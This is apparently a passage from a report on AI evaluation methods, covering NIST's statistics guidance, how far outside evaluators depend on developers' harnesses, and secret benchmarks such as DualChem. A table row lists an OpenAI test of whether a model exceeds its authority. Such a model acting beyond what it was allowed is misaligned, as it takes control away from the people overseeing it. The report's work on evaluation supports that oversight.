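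The second publication, AI 800-3, is about statistics. NIST's February summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Suppose each model in the earlier 500-prompt comparison always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A's lead on those prompts is then exactly 4 points, with no sampling error, but the interval for its lead on similar prompts is still about 1 to 7 points. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in one kind of accuracy and not in the other, and it wants evaluators to specify which they mean.

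NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In a simple version,

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where P is the chance of a correct answer. NIST applied the approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower intervals than a simple average, at the cost of more assumptions.

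The difficulty estimates can also help identify bad questions. A question with a wrong answer key will tend to look extremely hard because even the best models fail it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers, and NIST suggests that some of those labels may be wrong. But this approach works best for faults that affect all models. If a parser misreads only one model's replies, the errors will mostly show up as a lower ability estimate for that model.

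The published results above follow these recommendations unevenly. METR gives intervals for two of its readings and explains how the scoring rule changes them. Chen gives paired intervals that account for how sessions are grouped by task, and publishes item-level records. ARC Prize and OpenAI describe their harnesses clearly but publish their ARC-AGI-3 scores without intervals. For comparisons as large as theirs, describing the harness is probably more useful than giving an interval would be.

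### What outside evaluators share with developers

An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still use the developer's evaluation harness. If another team had rerun Chen's original harness, it would have got about 94% again. A rerun mainly checks whether the developer reported its results accurately.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Harness | What came from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Sol | METR's | METR's | Access to the model and its reasoning, other benchmark scores |
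| ARC Prize's Standard test of Astra | ARC Prize's | ARC Prize's | The model |
| ARC Prize's Provider Adapter test of Astra | ARC Prize's | ARC Prize's, with OpenAI's memory features | The model and its memory features |
| OpenAI's July test of Sol | ARC Prize's public games | OpenAI's version | The model and the changes to the harness |
| OpenAI's test of whether Astra exceeds its authority | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | The whole evaluation |

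METR used its own instrument but did not fully control publication. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood that these teams would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result of their review. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

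The International Network advises outside evaluators to do a trial run, check that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model, but it also poses a less obvious threat to independence. Errors that happen to bring the results into line with the published scores will go unnoticed unless the evaluator also reads some transcripts when the scores match.

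The network also recommends using separate items for tuning prompts and settings and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This protects against choosing settings that happen to suit particular questions, but it can make the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 500 items, keeping only 20% for the final score leaves 100 items and more than doubles the standard error.

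NIST is building tests that AI developers do not control. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the agency started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden datasets with common scoring. The programme begins with models that process both images and text, and tests them on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the company Scale AI had built a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, with NIST's renamed AI centre. The benchmark has 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale has tested about 30 models on it.

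Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also makes errors in the answer key harder for outsiders to find. Scale says that doctoral-level reviewers checked the questions, which should reduce such errors. A separate team could still check the scoring with blinded labels, under a confidentiality agreement.

DualChem is also meant to measure uplift, the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. A benchmark measures this only indirectly, by scoring the model's answers. A more direct method is a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who rely on something like an internet search. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February.
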